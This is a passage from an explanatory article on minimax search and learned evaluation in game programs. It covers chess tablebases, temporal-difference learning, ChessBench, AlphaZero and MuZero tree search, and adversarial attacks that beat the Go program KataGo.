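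These explanations are compatible, and it is hard to say how much each contributes. In *Search Versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko studied the king and rook against king ending. They concluded that the similarity of neighbouring positions and the many chances to blunder were not enough to explain why minimax works.

Experimenters have still found situations in two chess endings and in kalah, an African board game, where deeper search hurts. In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues wrote that which combinations of factors matter most was a long-standing open question. Outside two-player games, Luštrek found that the pathology was common, though not very strong, when programs searched for paths on maps from commercial computer games.

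### Choosing the highest estimate

Maximising over uncertain estimates also creates a bias. Suppose two moves are both truly worth 0, and the evaluation function scores each of them +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each score is right on average. But the higher of the two is −1 only if both are −1, which happens a quarter of the time, so its expected value is

¾ × (+1) + ¼ × (−1) = +0.5

With three equal moves the expected maximum is +0.75, and with ten it is above +0.99. Minimising by Black lowers the average, to +0.125 if Black first chooses between two pairs of equal moves for White. Another choice by White higher in the tree raises it to about +0.62.

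A bias can change which move the program plays when some moves lead to more options or less reliable estimates than others. If it affects all moves equally, the choice stays the same. Suppose White has a safe move that is worth +0.3 and scored correctly. Another move allows only one reply, after which White chooses between the two positions from the example above. This second line is truly worth 0, but it looks like +1 three times out of four, so the program usually plays it and gives up the +0.3 advantage.

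The bias can also be useful by accident. Beal mentions experiments in which minimax search improved judgements even though the evaluation function produced random numbers. One plausible reason is that the maximum of many random numbers tends to be higher than the maximum of a few. The search therefore favours positions where the player has many moves and the opponent has few, and mobility is an advantage in chess.

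Taking the maximum can also reduce errors. In Luštrek's example of a choice between two positions, if the function scores the better one too low, the worse one may score higher, and using that score partly corrects the error. He found that such corrections are more common than overestimates caused by the worse position, so the value passed up the tree tends to be closer to the true value. Sadikov and colleagues also found a bias in their rook ending, and argued that this bias had hidden the benefits of minimax in earlier studies.

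### A stand-in for winning

With exact outcomes, minimax guarantees a result in the game. With estimates, it guarantees only a minimum score at the search limit, against an opponent who tries to lower that score. The program maximises this backed-up estimate as a stand-in for winning, whether or not the estimate should be called its goal. If the estimate is good, the difference between maximising it and trying to win is hardly noticeable. Shannon expected his machine to play "brilliantly" within its limits, sacrificing a queen whenever it could calculate that it would win more material or give checkmate. He also noted that changing a few weights would change its style, for example by making weak pawns count for more. This would change the estimate the program maximises without changing the rules for winning at chess.

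A program that searches to a limited depth can fail to win some easy endings. With king and rook against king, White can force checkmate, but from some positions it takes sixteen moves, or more than thirty plies. Suppose a program searches twenty plies, can't reach the checkmate, and scores positions by how close the enemy king is to the edge of the board. It may need only ten plies to drive the king there. A line that starts at once and a line that first wastes several moves then end with the same score, so minimax may choose either. The program can keep wasting moves on later turns until the fifty-move rule makes the game a draw.

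## Learned value functions and policies

The minimax formula gives the exact value of a position, V\*(s), from the values of the positions one ply away. A player who could look up V\* would therefore have to search only one ply. A player with the exact action-values, Q\*(s,a), would only have to compare those of the legal moves.

A depth-limited search that uses V\* as its evaluation function returns V\*(s) at any depth, so searching deeper does not change the result. A search that always reaches the end of the game needs no evaluation function. Exact values and deep search are therefore substitutes, and a program can use some of each.

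Suppose a program for the stone game has a table of exact values for piles of up to four stones and guesses 0 for larger piles. The winning move from ten stones is to remove two, but a one-ply search scores all three moves 0. A three-ply search finds the win because, however many stones the opponent takes from the remaining eight, the program can then leave four, which the table lists as lost for the opponent. Without the table, the program would have to search five plies to find the win.

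### Endgame tablebases

Chess programs have tables like this for positions with few pieces. An *endgame tablebase* holds the exact value of every position with a given set of pieces. To build one for king and rook against king, a program lists every arrangement of the three pieces with either side to move, and marks the checkmates as losses for the side to move. It then applies two rules over and over:

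- if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent, the position is a win;
- if every legal move leads to a win for the opponent, the position is a loss.

When neither rule applies to any more positions, the remaining positions are draws. If Black can take the rook, the program looks up the result in the table for two bare kings, where every position is a draw. This procedure is the minimax calculation run backwards from the end of the game. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) calls the general method backwards induction.

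The round in which the program marks a position also gives the number of plies to checkmate. This matters because V\* doesn't distinguish a quick win from a slow one. With king and rook against king, most moves that keep the rook safe are worth +1. A player who knew only V\* would still win eventually if the position included the fifty-move counter. As the counter rose, moves that wasted too much time would drop to 0, and the player would avoid them. In a table that leaves out the counter to save space, the values don't drop in this way, so the table also has to record some measure of progress.

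Complete tablebases cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, except those where castling is still possible. That is more than 400 trillion positions, but a tiny fraction of the 10^43 entries in Shannon's imaginary dictionary. A program with a tablebase plays these endings perfectly without any search, because its builders did the minimax calculation in advance.

### Learning from play

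Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, so programs have to estimate their values. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a draughts program that improved its own estimates, and described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). Like Shannon's chess program, it scored positions with a weighted sum of features. It adjusted the weights to bring a position's score closer to the one returned by a search several plies deep. The program also stored positions with their searched scores. When a later search ended at a stored position, the program could use the stored score, which gave it the benefit of a deeper search.

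An evaluation function can agree with search and still be wrong. For example, a function that gives every unfinished position 0 agrees perfectly with any search that doesn't reach the end of the game. Samuel's program did not adjust its weights to match the results of games, so he fixed the weight of one feature, piece advantage, to keep the others from drifting.

*Temporal-difference learning*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 1988, uses the results of games directly. After a move from position s to position s′, the program changes its estimate of s as follows:

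V(s) ← V(s) + α(−V(s′) − V(s))

The term −V(s′) is the value of the new position to the player who has just moved, and α is a small number that sets the step size. If the game is over, V(s′) is the actual outcome. Suppose a program for the stone game estimates V(5) = 0 and V(4) = −0.6, and a player takes one stone from five. With α = 0.1, the new estimate of V(5) is 0 + 0.1 × (0.6 − 0) = 0.06. In the first game, only the estimate for the position before the final move shifts towards an actual outcome, but over many games this information spreads back to earlier positions.

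The values that the program learns this way depend on how the players choose their moves. If both play at random, V(3) tends to 0, as in the earlier example, although V\*(3) = +1. To learn V\* from such games, the program has to assume a best reply even when the opponent doesn't play it. Michael Littman did this in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1994) with a method called *minimax-Q*. For games with alternating moves, it comes to

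Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(−max over b of Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a))

where b ranges over the opponent's replies. If the program keeps trying every move in every position and reduces α at a suitable rate, its estimates approach Q\*, even if the players often move at random.

Littman designed the method for games in which both players move at once, where the best strategy may be a mixed one. The program then learns a value Q(s,a,o) for every pair of moves, with o for the opponent's, and the value of a position is

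V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s,a,o)

where π gives the probability of each of the player's own moves and the sum runs over those moves. He tested it on a simple form of football on a grid of four by five squares. After training, he froze each player and trained a challenger to exploit its weaknesses. Players trained by ordinary Q-learning, which settle on a fixed move in each position, won no games against their challengers, while the minimax-Q players won more than a third.

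Self-play can supply the games that these methods need. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon combined self-play, temporal-difference learning and a neural network, and came close to the strength of the best human players. Researchers still use temporal-difference learning. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) use it to train a chess network that scores positions from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, so the difference that drives learning is (1 − v(s′)) − v(s).

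### Learning from a stronger player

A program can also learn by imitating a stronger player, such as a search program. According to Maharaj and colleagues, for example, Stockfish's developers trained its network to predict what their older, hand-written function would return after a search of moderate depth, so the network works as a "search depth multiplier". It takes about twice as long per position as the old function, but its better estimates more than make up for the lost speed.

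Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how much of Stockfish's play a network could reproduce without the search. For their dataset, ChessBench, they took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and extracted about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in these positions, which produced the 15.3 billion action-values. The researchers converted each score c, in hundredths of a pawn, to a win percentage:

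win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c))

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59% and an advantage of nine pawns 96%. Every forced checkmate counts as 100%.

They then trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The largest had 270 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Given a position and a move, it outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of win percentage. The program runs the network once per legal move and plays the move with the highest average predicted win percentage.

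The researchers also trained networks to predict state-values, and others to predict only Stockfish's best move, which is called *behavioural cloning*. They compared the three methods using small networks with 9 million parameters. Trained on the same games, the action-value player was 235 Elo points stronger than the state-value player and 492 points stronger than the clone. But the same games yield about thirty action-values for every state-value. When each network learned from 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value players were about equally strong, and both were about 250 points ahead of the clone. The researchers think the clone does worse because its examples include only the best move and no information about the others.

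Their main results are for action-value networks:

| Player | Search during play? | Elo in the researchers' tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | no | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | no | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

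The network can't have solved the puzzles by memorising positions, because only 1.33% of the 10,000 starting positions were in the training data, and a puzzle counts as solved only if every move matches the solution. The network is still 412 rating points weaker than its teacher, so its expected score against the teacher is about 9%. A better teacher might not help much, since giving Stockfish ten times as long per move did not improve a small network's puzzle score.

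The different pools of players may partly explain why the largest network's Lichess blitz rating was so much higher against humans (2895) than against other programs (2299). Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that humans tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes that humans miss. The strong players who reviewed the games supported the tactical explanation. They found that in most of the network's losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder could account for the result. Even a short search often prevents such blunders.

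### Repetitions and won games

Because a FEN string leaves out earlier positions, the network cannot detect whether a move would repeat a position for the third time. Ruoss and colleagues work around this by setting the win percentage of such a move to 50%. This stops the program from completing a repetition by accident when it is winning, but doesn't help it avoid being forced into one several moves later.

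The program also had trouble finishing games it was winning. The highest of the 128 ranges includes every advantage of more than about 13 pawns and every forced checkmate. In one game, a small network could have forced checkmate in three moves but played a move that led to checkmate in five. The longer plan would still have won if the network had followed it, but the program starts afresh at every move and may switch between plans without completing any. The researchers therefore checked whether the program's five best moves all scored above 99%. If they did and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest.

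The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2024) objected that this remedy brings search back into a program whose main claimed achievement is playing without it. More importantly, he argued that the network learned from a superhuman expert rather than from watching people play. He estimated that Stockfish can evaluate about 250,000 positions in 50 milliseconds, so each of the 15.3 billion training values condenses a search of roughly that size. Goldberg makes one minor error, describing the win percentage as the share of winning positions among the possible continuations when it is a converted minimax score. A count of wins would be a much worse guide, as it was with five stones.

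Goldberg also argues that a player trained on win percentages may wander forever in a won position and has no way to avoid this. That is true of a network that scores all winning moves alike, but not of the method in general. The input includes the fifty-move counter, so accurate values would fall as the limit approached and steer the player towards checkmate. In practice, the network would have to learn those values well, and it would have many chances to blunder in a long game before reaching checkmate. His objection about repetition can't be answered this way, because the input lacks the necessary information.

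The program also depends on the rules of chess during play. The state-value version uses them for its one-ply search, and even the action-value version needs a list of legal moves. When the researchers let the action-value version choose from all 1,968 moves in their notation, it picked a legal one in at most 10.5% of positions, because it had never been trained to score illegal moves. The clone, which had learned only from legal moves, picked a legal move at least 99.5% of the time.

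### Stronger networks since 2024

Later networks have outperformed ChessBench's with much less computation. The developers of Leela Chess Zero trained these networks on self-play games instead of Stockfish's scores. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, report a rating of 2347 for a network that plays directly from its policy, on a scale where ChessBench's largest network has 2299. *Chessformer* raises this to 2374, with less than a fiftieth of the ChessBench network's computation per move. The same network reaches 2466 if it instead rates the position after every legal move, which takes about twenty times as much computation as using the policy. Monroe and Chalmers describe this second method as emulating a depth-1 search. Leela also used search to generate the training games, examining 600 positions per move.

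A learned value can be more accurate than a very deep search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a losing position, built a *fortress*, a defensive formation that the stronger side can't break. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still scored its opponent as losing by the equivalent of seven pawns, and its score stayed above three for more than a hundred moves. Without any search, the network put the probability of a draw at 76%. No line of play makes progress against a fortress, but a search that stops early detects only that one side has more pieces. The developers picked this example to show their network's strengths, so it is weak evidence of how often learned values outperform deep search.

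Forced checkmates show the opposite weakness. Miłosz and colleagues tested the *Chessformer* network's policy on puzzles that require checkmate in a given number of moves.

| Moves to checkmate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Longer puzzles give the network more chances to go wrong, but this explains only a small part of the drop. If every move were as easy to find as a checkmate in one, the last figure would be above 99%. A full nine-ply search would find every checkmate in five.

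Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the network by self-play without search, using the temporal-difference rule above. The share of solved checkmates in four rose from 77% to 81%, but the best version gained only about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8. They note that even this gain is probably overstated, because they picked the best of many versions. A high puzzle score is also weak evidence of strong play. When they trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone, it solved 96.8% of a large general set, up from 93.9%, but its rating fell by about 260 Elo points and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original.

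They also avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks. The evidence for grandmaster strength comes mostly from fast online games, and nobody has tested the networks at the slow time limits of classical tournaments. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports one of the few other results, a 5–0 win against a player rated above 2100.

Ratings also change with the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rates ChessBench's small, medium and large networks against Stockfish at 2403, 2584 and 2505. The medium network rates above the large one, although the large one was stronger in the original tournament. In the same paper, a weaker network, ChessLFM, improves from 1687 to 2001 when it uses its own three-ply search, which takes about thirty times as long per move. *CHSM8*'s best networks match that strength without search because they are better trained.

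Some networks are harder to classify. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) presents DiffuSearch, which predicts later moves and positions along with the next move. Information about future moves affects its choice, so DiffuSearch does look ahead, but it does not build a tree of alternatives and compare them.

### Unfamiliar positions

All these networks learned from ordinary chess, and their values could be poor in positions that ordinary games rarely produce. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this with a 270-million-parameter network. They trained it by behavioural cloning on ChessBench after removing about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. During the tests, the network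 could choose any move, legal or not.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
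| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks for White | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The first column of results is more impressive, because the network almost always moved the pieces correctly even though it had never encountered a board with three queens. In the puzzles with promoted pieces, its only illegal moves were with *pinned* pieces, which can't move because that would expose their own king to attack. It made this mistake in 4 of the 342 positions with a pinned piece. Such a move follows the piece's pattern of movement, and a player has to consider what the opponent could do next to rule it out.

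The second column is harder to interpret because most starting positions have several good moves, so the network can disagree with Stockfish and still play well. Its choice was among Stockfish's top ten moves 89% of the time. In the positions with many knights and rooks, it chose Stockfish's preferred move 2% of the time, which Mészáros and colleagues count as a failure to adapt. But White's advantage there is so large that many moves must win, so the network could still win without finding Stockfish's preferred move.

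Whole games give a better measure of strength. Mészáros and colleagues played the network against five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 500 games in each form of chess. It scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960. Unfamiliar opening moves can't fully explain the drop, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games. Ruoss and colleagues had found a similar drop with their smallest network, whose Lichess rating against programs was 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes the Chess960 play of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network as closer to amateur level.

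On Lichess, though, the cloned network's ratings were nearly the same, at 1550 in fast standard games and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also depend on familiar patterns and lose strength in Chess960, while Stockfish searches just as well from any starting position. This is plausible, but the comparison is rough because the opponents differed. Humans made up 14% of opponents in standard chess and 57% in Chess960, and the average opponent's rating was 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. The network also drew 41% of its fast standard games on Lichess, compared with 5% against Stockfish, and the researchers attribute the draws to its inability to detect repetitions.

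The hardest test was Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network scored 15% and finished behind all five versions of a Stockfish adapted to the variant. According to the paper's results table, it won more games as Black (45 of 250) than as White (31 of 250), even though Black's aim in Horde never occurs in standard chess. Capturing undefended pawns is usually good in standard chess too, so the network could win some of these games without adjusting to the new aim.

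## Programs that combine search with learned values

A short search can find tactics that trained networks miss, but it needs good value estimates for the positions where it stops. The strongest game programs therefore combine search with a trained network, in one of two main designs.

The first design, used in Stockfish, keeps alpha-beta search and replaces the hand-written evaluation function with a small, fast neural network. The second, used in AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, combines a much larger network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows the game tree mostly along lines that have scored well so far.

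### Many positions or few

Stockfish's network is "efficiently updatable". A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program can adjust the network's previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes each evaluation fast enough for a search that covers millions of positions.

Stockfish also takes shortcuts that, unlike alpha-beta pruning, can change the minimax value. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, lists those used in the 2016 version. In *null-move pruning*, the program searches the position as if the side to move had passed. If the result is still too good for the opponent to have allowed the position, the program skips the full search, assuming that some legal move is at least as good as passing. This assumption fails in *zugzwang*, where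 every legal move makes things worse, so the program uses simple tests to avoid the shortcut in such positions. The program also searches unpromising moves less deeply.

AlphaZero's network has two outputs, a policy and a value between −1 and +1. The policy directs the search towards plausible moves, so the program needs to examine far fewer positions. In 2017, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish 8 examined about 70 million.

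In a 100-game match against Stockfish 8 at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. The result is weak evidence of how the two designs compare now, because Stockfish 8 still had a hand-written evaluation function. The programs also ran on different hardware, with AlphaZero using four specialised chips and Stockfish using 64 processor threads.

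### One round of the tree search

Monte Carlo tree search repeats the same short procedure, called a *simulation*, hundreds or thousands of times before each move. For every move a in every position s of its tree, the program stores three numbers: the probability P(s,a) from the policy, known as the *prior*; the number of visits N(s,a); and the mean value Q(s,a) of the results of those visits. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, set out the procedure in detail. It comes to four steps:

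1. Select: starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest selection score, again and again, until the line reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expand: add that position to the tree, with zero visits for each of its moves.
3. Evaluate: run the network once on the new position to get its value and the priors of its moves. If the game is over, AlphaZero uses the actual outcome.
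4. Back up: go back along the line, add one visit to each move on it and include the new value in each mean, changing the sign at every ply.

The selection score is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

where the total counts the visits to all moves from s, and c is a number that the developers choose. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly and moves with few visits so far. It shrinks as a move collects visits, so the results gradually outweigh the policy's first impression.

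Suppose a position has two moves, with nine visits between them, and c = 1.

| | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|
| Prior P | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Visits N | 8 | 1 |
| Mean value Q | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second term of the score | 0.7 × 3/9 = 0.23 | 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.45 |
| Selection score | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The next simulation follows the second move, although the policy assigned the first a higher probability. Suppose it continues through one of the opponent's replies to a new position, which the network values at −0.5 for the searching player. The second move now has two visits and a mean value of (0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.1. The scores become 0.35 for the first move and 0.22 for the second, so the following simulation returns to the first move.

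When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits, even if another move has a higher mean. A high mean from one or two visits may be due to chance, as it was for the second move here. A move collects many visits only if its score stays high as the search continues.

"Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling. In older programs, each simulation ended with a *rollout*, a quick and often random continuation to the end of the game. Rollouts are noisy, so a program needed many of them to judge a position. Chess programs that used rollouts were much weaker than alpha-beta programs. AlphaZero replaced the rollout with the network's estimate of the position's value.

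### Averaging and minimax

The mean value of the replies to a move seems a poor guide to the move's worth when the opponent will pick the best one. Suppose a move allows three replies, worth +0.6, +0.6 and −1 to the searching player. The opponent will choose the third, so the move's minimax value is −1. But if the search has visited each reply once, the mean is about +0.07, which makes a losing move look slightly better than a draw.

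The selection step corrects this as the search goes on. On the opponent's turn, the program uses values from the opponent's point of view, which are −0.6, −0.6 and +1, so it keeps returning to the refutation. The table assumes equal priors, c = 1 and fixed values.

| Visits to all three replies | Visits to the refutation | Average for the searching player |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +0.07 |
| 10 | 8 | −0.68 |
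| 30 | 28 | −0.89 |
| 90 | 88 | −0.96 |

The search tries one of the other replies again at the 98th visit. These retries make up a shrinking share of the visits, so the average approaches −1. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this type of search converges to the minimax value in zero-sum games. But convergence requires unlimited visits, and after only a few the program can badly overrate a move that has a single refutation.

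Averaging the network's evaluations makes the search less sensitive to errors in them. Silver and colleagues argue that such errors tend to cancel out in an average over many positions, while minimax passes the largest ones up the tree. For example, if each estimate is right on average, their mean is too, but the highest of them tends to be too high. The argument depends on the errors being largely independent. Averaging doesn't help if the network misjudges a whole family of related positions in the same way.

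### How search trains the network

AlphaZero also uses its search as a teacher. It starts with random settings in its network and plays games against itself, running 800 simulations for each move. The share of visits that each move receives becomes a probability, written π(a), and the program picks its move at random according to these probabilities. The game's final outcome is z. Training then changes the network's parameters to reduce

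(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty for large parameters. Here v is the value that the network gave the position and p(a) the probability that it gave each move. The first part is smallest when the value matches the outcome, and the second when the policy matches the search.

Suppose the policy gave two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the network valued the position at 0.1. The search then spent 600 of its 800 visits on the second move, and the player lost the game. The value part of the loss is (−1 − 0.1)² = 1.21. The policy part is 0.99, and would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the policy matched the search's visit shares of 0.25 and 0.75. Training moves the network slightly towards both targets. Later searches start from better priors and values, so they produce better targets.

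AlphaZero's network learns from its own search, which improves along with the network, whereas a network that imitates Stockfish learns from a fixed program. Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based search*, treat AlphaZero's learning as a case of *generalised policy iteration*, which alternates between estimating the values of the current policy and shifting the policy towards moves with higher values.

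In the stone game, one such step can find the winning move even when the values come from random play. If both players move at random after the first move, removing one, two or three stones from a pile of five is worth +1/3, 0 and 0 respectively. A policy that takes the highest-valued move removes one stone, which is the only winning move.

With exact values, a step like this never makes a policy worse, and repeating it in every position leads to perfect play. Networks only approximate the values, so AlphaZero has no such guarantee. The program must also keep trying moves to which its policy assigns low probability, or it could never find the good ones among them. During self-play, AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the priors of the moves in the current position.

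The chess version trained for nine hours on 44 million games, using about 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and 64 more to train the network.

### Elo with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues also included AlphaZero and Leela in the tournament they ran for their own networks. Each of the two programs played in three forms: directly from its policy, from its state-values (a one-ply search), and with a search of 400 simulations per move.

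| Program | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, Elo | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Each row uses the same network throughout, so the differences within a row come from how the program uses it. Compared with the value-only player, the search adds 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. With these advantages, AlphaZero would score about 94% and Leela about 93% against their own networks without the deeper search. A search of 400 simulations is small; in its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined 200 times as many positions every second.

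A better network can also make up for less search. Leela's value-only player is rated within 52 Elo points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so its expected score against AlphaZero is about 43%.

The differences between ratings are more reliable than the ratings themselves. Monroe and Chalmers list AlphaZero's policy-only and value-only players at 1620 and 1853, well below the figures above, but the 233-point gap is close to the 215 in the table.

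### Learning the model too

AlphaZero learns its policy and values, but its developers give it the rules of the game. Its successor MuZero, the program that Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced, learns a model as well. The model has three parts:

- the first turns the recent history of the game into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*;
- the second takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward;
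- the third takes a hidden state and predicts a policy and a value.

The tree search works as before, but with hidden states in place of positions. To train the model, the program gives it a position from a finished game, then the next five moves one at a time. After each move, the program compares the model's predictions with the search probabilities, outcome and rewards from that game.

MuZero uses the real rules only to list the legal moves in the current position, so deeper in the tree it could consider an illegal move or continue past checkmate. In practice, the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games, and it is trained to keep predicting the same value after a game ends.

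MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its training searches in Go took about a tenth of a second, but its learned model still worked as well as the exact rules in ten-second searches. On 57 Atari video games, the benefit of longer searches levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

Hamrick and colleagues tested the role of search in MuZero. They trained versions that searched at only some stages, on eight tasks that included Go on a nine-by-nine board, video games and simulated robots. They measured performance on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the full program scores 100%.

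| What the program uses deep search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one step of look-ahead, to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing moves in the final test | 100% |

On most tasks, search helped mainly during training and added little in the final test. It still helped a lot in the final test in Go, which fits the large Elo gains in chess, and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a jointed pendulum. The depth of the training searches mattered less than one might expect. Even in Go, looking only two steps ahead was enough to learn a reasonable policy.

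Another of their experiments shows how much the search relies on its policy. They replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every move whether or not the policy favours it. Performance collapsed, even when the program used an exact simulator instead of its learned model. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the program did substantially worse than its policy alone. The researchers attribute this to the value function having learned little about positions that follow from moves the policy avoids. The breadth-first search visited those positions and used the inaccurate values it got for them.

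### A learner based on minimax

Quentin Cohen-Solal's *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) proposes Descent, a minimax search that can train a network in place of Monte Carlo tree search. Descent uses a value network but no policy. Like AlphaZero, it grows its tree unevenly, but it backs up maxima and minima instead of averages. During training, it follows the line that currently looks best to the end of the game, so actual outcomes enter the tree early.

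Descent also learns from more of its search than AlphaZero does. It trains on every position in the tree, with the minimax value from the tree as the target, while AlphaZero trains on the positions that occurred in its games, with the final result as the value target. Samuel's draughts program also learned from scores produced by search, but its searches usually stopped before the end of the game.

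*Minimax Strikes Back* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2021) compared Descent with Polygames, which follows AlphaZero's method. Each author had helped develop one of the two systems. Both systems trained for 30 days on 11×11 Hex and then played MoHex 2.0, a former champion program. Descent did much better, although Polygames had evaluated three times as many positions.

The comparison used modest hardware and mostly default settings for Polygames. Each Polygames run had one graphics processor, while the system's tournament networks for other games had trained on 100 to 300. The result therefore shows that training with minimax can work better when computing power is scarce, but it doesn't show which method is better with much more computing power.

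Descent is now the core of a learning program called Athénan. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (2026) extends it to games with more than two players. The program keeps a separate value for each player and assumes that each maximises their own. It can't simply flip the sign of one value at every ply, because one player's gain is no longer a single opponent's loss. Each evaluation function in the study took ten days to train.

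### The leading chess engines

Both designs remain in use in 2026. Leela's developers described a new network for their tree search that year in *Chessformer*, and Stockfish still pairs alpha-beta search with a small network.

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues called Stockfish 16 the strongest chess engine. It also finished ahead of Leela in their tournament, but the two programs' search limits were too different for a fair comparison. Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, wrote that many people consider Stockfish capable of almost perfect play. They say that Komodo Dragon, which has won several computer world championships, works on similar principles. New versions appear often, so these 2024 rankings are only a rough guide to the order in 2026.

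Even these engines gain from more look-ahead. Gundawar and colleagues built a program that tries each legal move, uses one engine to predict the opponent's reply and uses a second to score the resulting position. With Stockfish as both engines, the program beat Stockfish alone by very large margins at short time limits and by smaller margins at longer ones. But in a position with *m* legal moves, it uses about 2*m* times as much computation as a single evaluation, or about 60 times as much in a typical chess position. Stockfish alone would also play better with 60 times as long per move, so the margins don't show that the program uses time more efficiently.

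### Wrong values in Go

Search can't always make up for a network's mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from KataGo, a superhuman Go program based on AlphaZero's method. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The program lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures that group before KataGo reacts to the danger. This "cyclic" attack can succeed even when KataGo searches with 10 million visits per move, 12,500 times as many as AlphaZero used in training.

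The search would register the loss if it reached the capture, but the policy decides which lines it follows, and the values along the way don't show the danger if the network rates the ring as safe. If the attacker needs three particular moves, and each gets only 1% of the visits that reach that turn, about one visit in a million follows all three. A real capture can take many more moves. Averaging the values doesn't help either, because the network makes the same mistake in every position on the way.

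KataGo's developer tried to correct the values by adding positions from such attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against a December 2023 version using 4,096 visits per move. The developer then added positions from that attack, but another attacker won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version using 65,536 visits.

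Both the attackers and the versions of KataGo changed between these tests, so the drop from 65% to 56% doesn't measure the effect of more search. The original attack won more often against a version of KataGo without this extra training, which suggests that the training helped but did not remove the weakness.

Human players can easily handle these positions correctly. One of the researchers behind the 2022 paper, an expert Go player, learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

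## How far human players search ahead

Human players examine far fewer positions than these programs, yet strong players still choose good moves in games too large to search to the end. They might do this by searching deeper than weaker players or by judging positions better. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about which matters more.

### The dispute over chess experts

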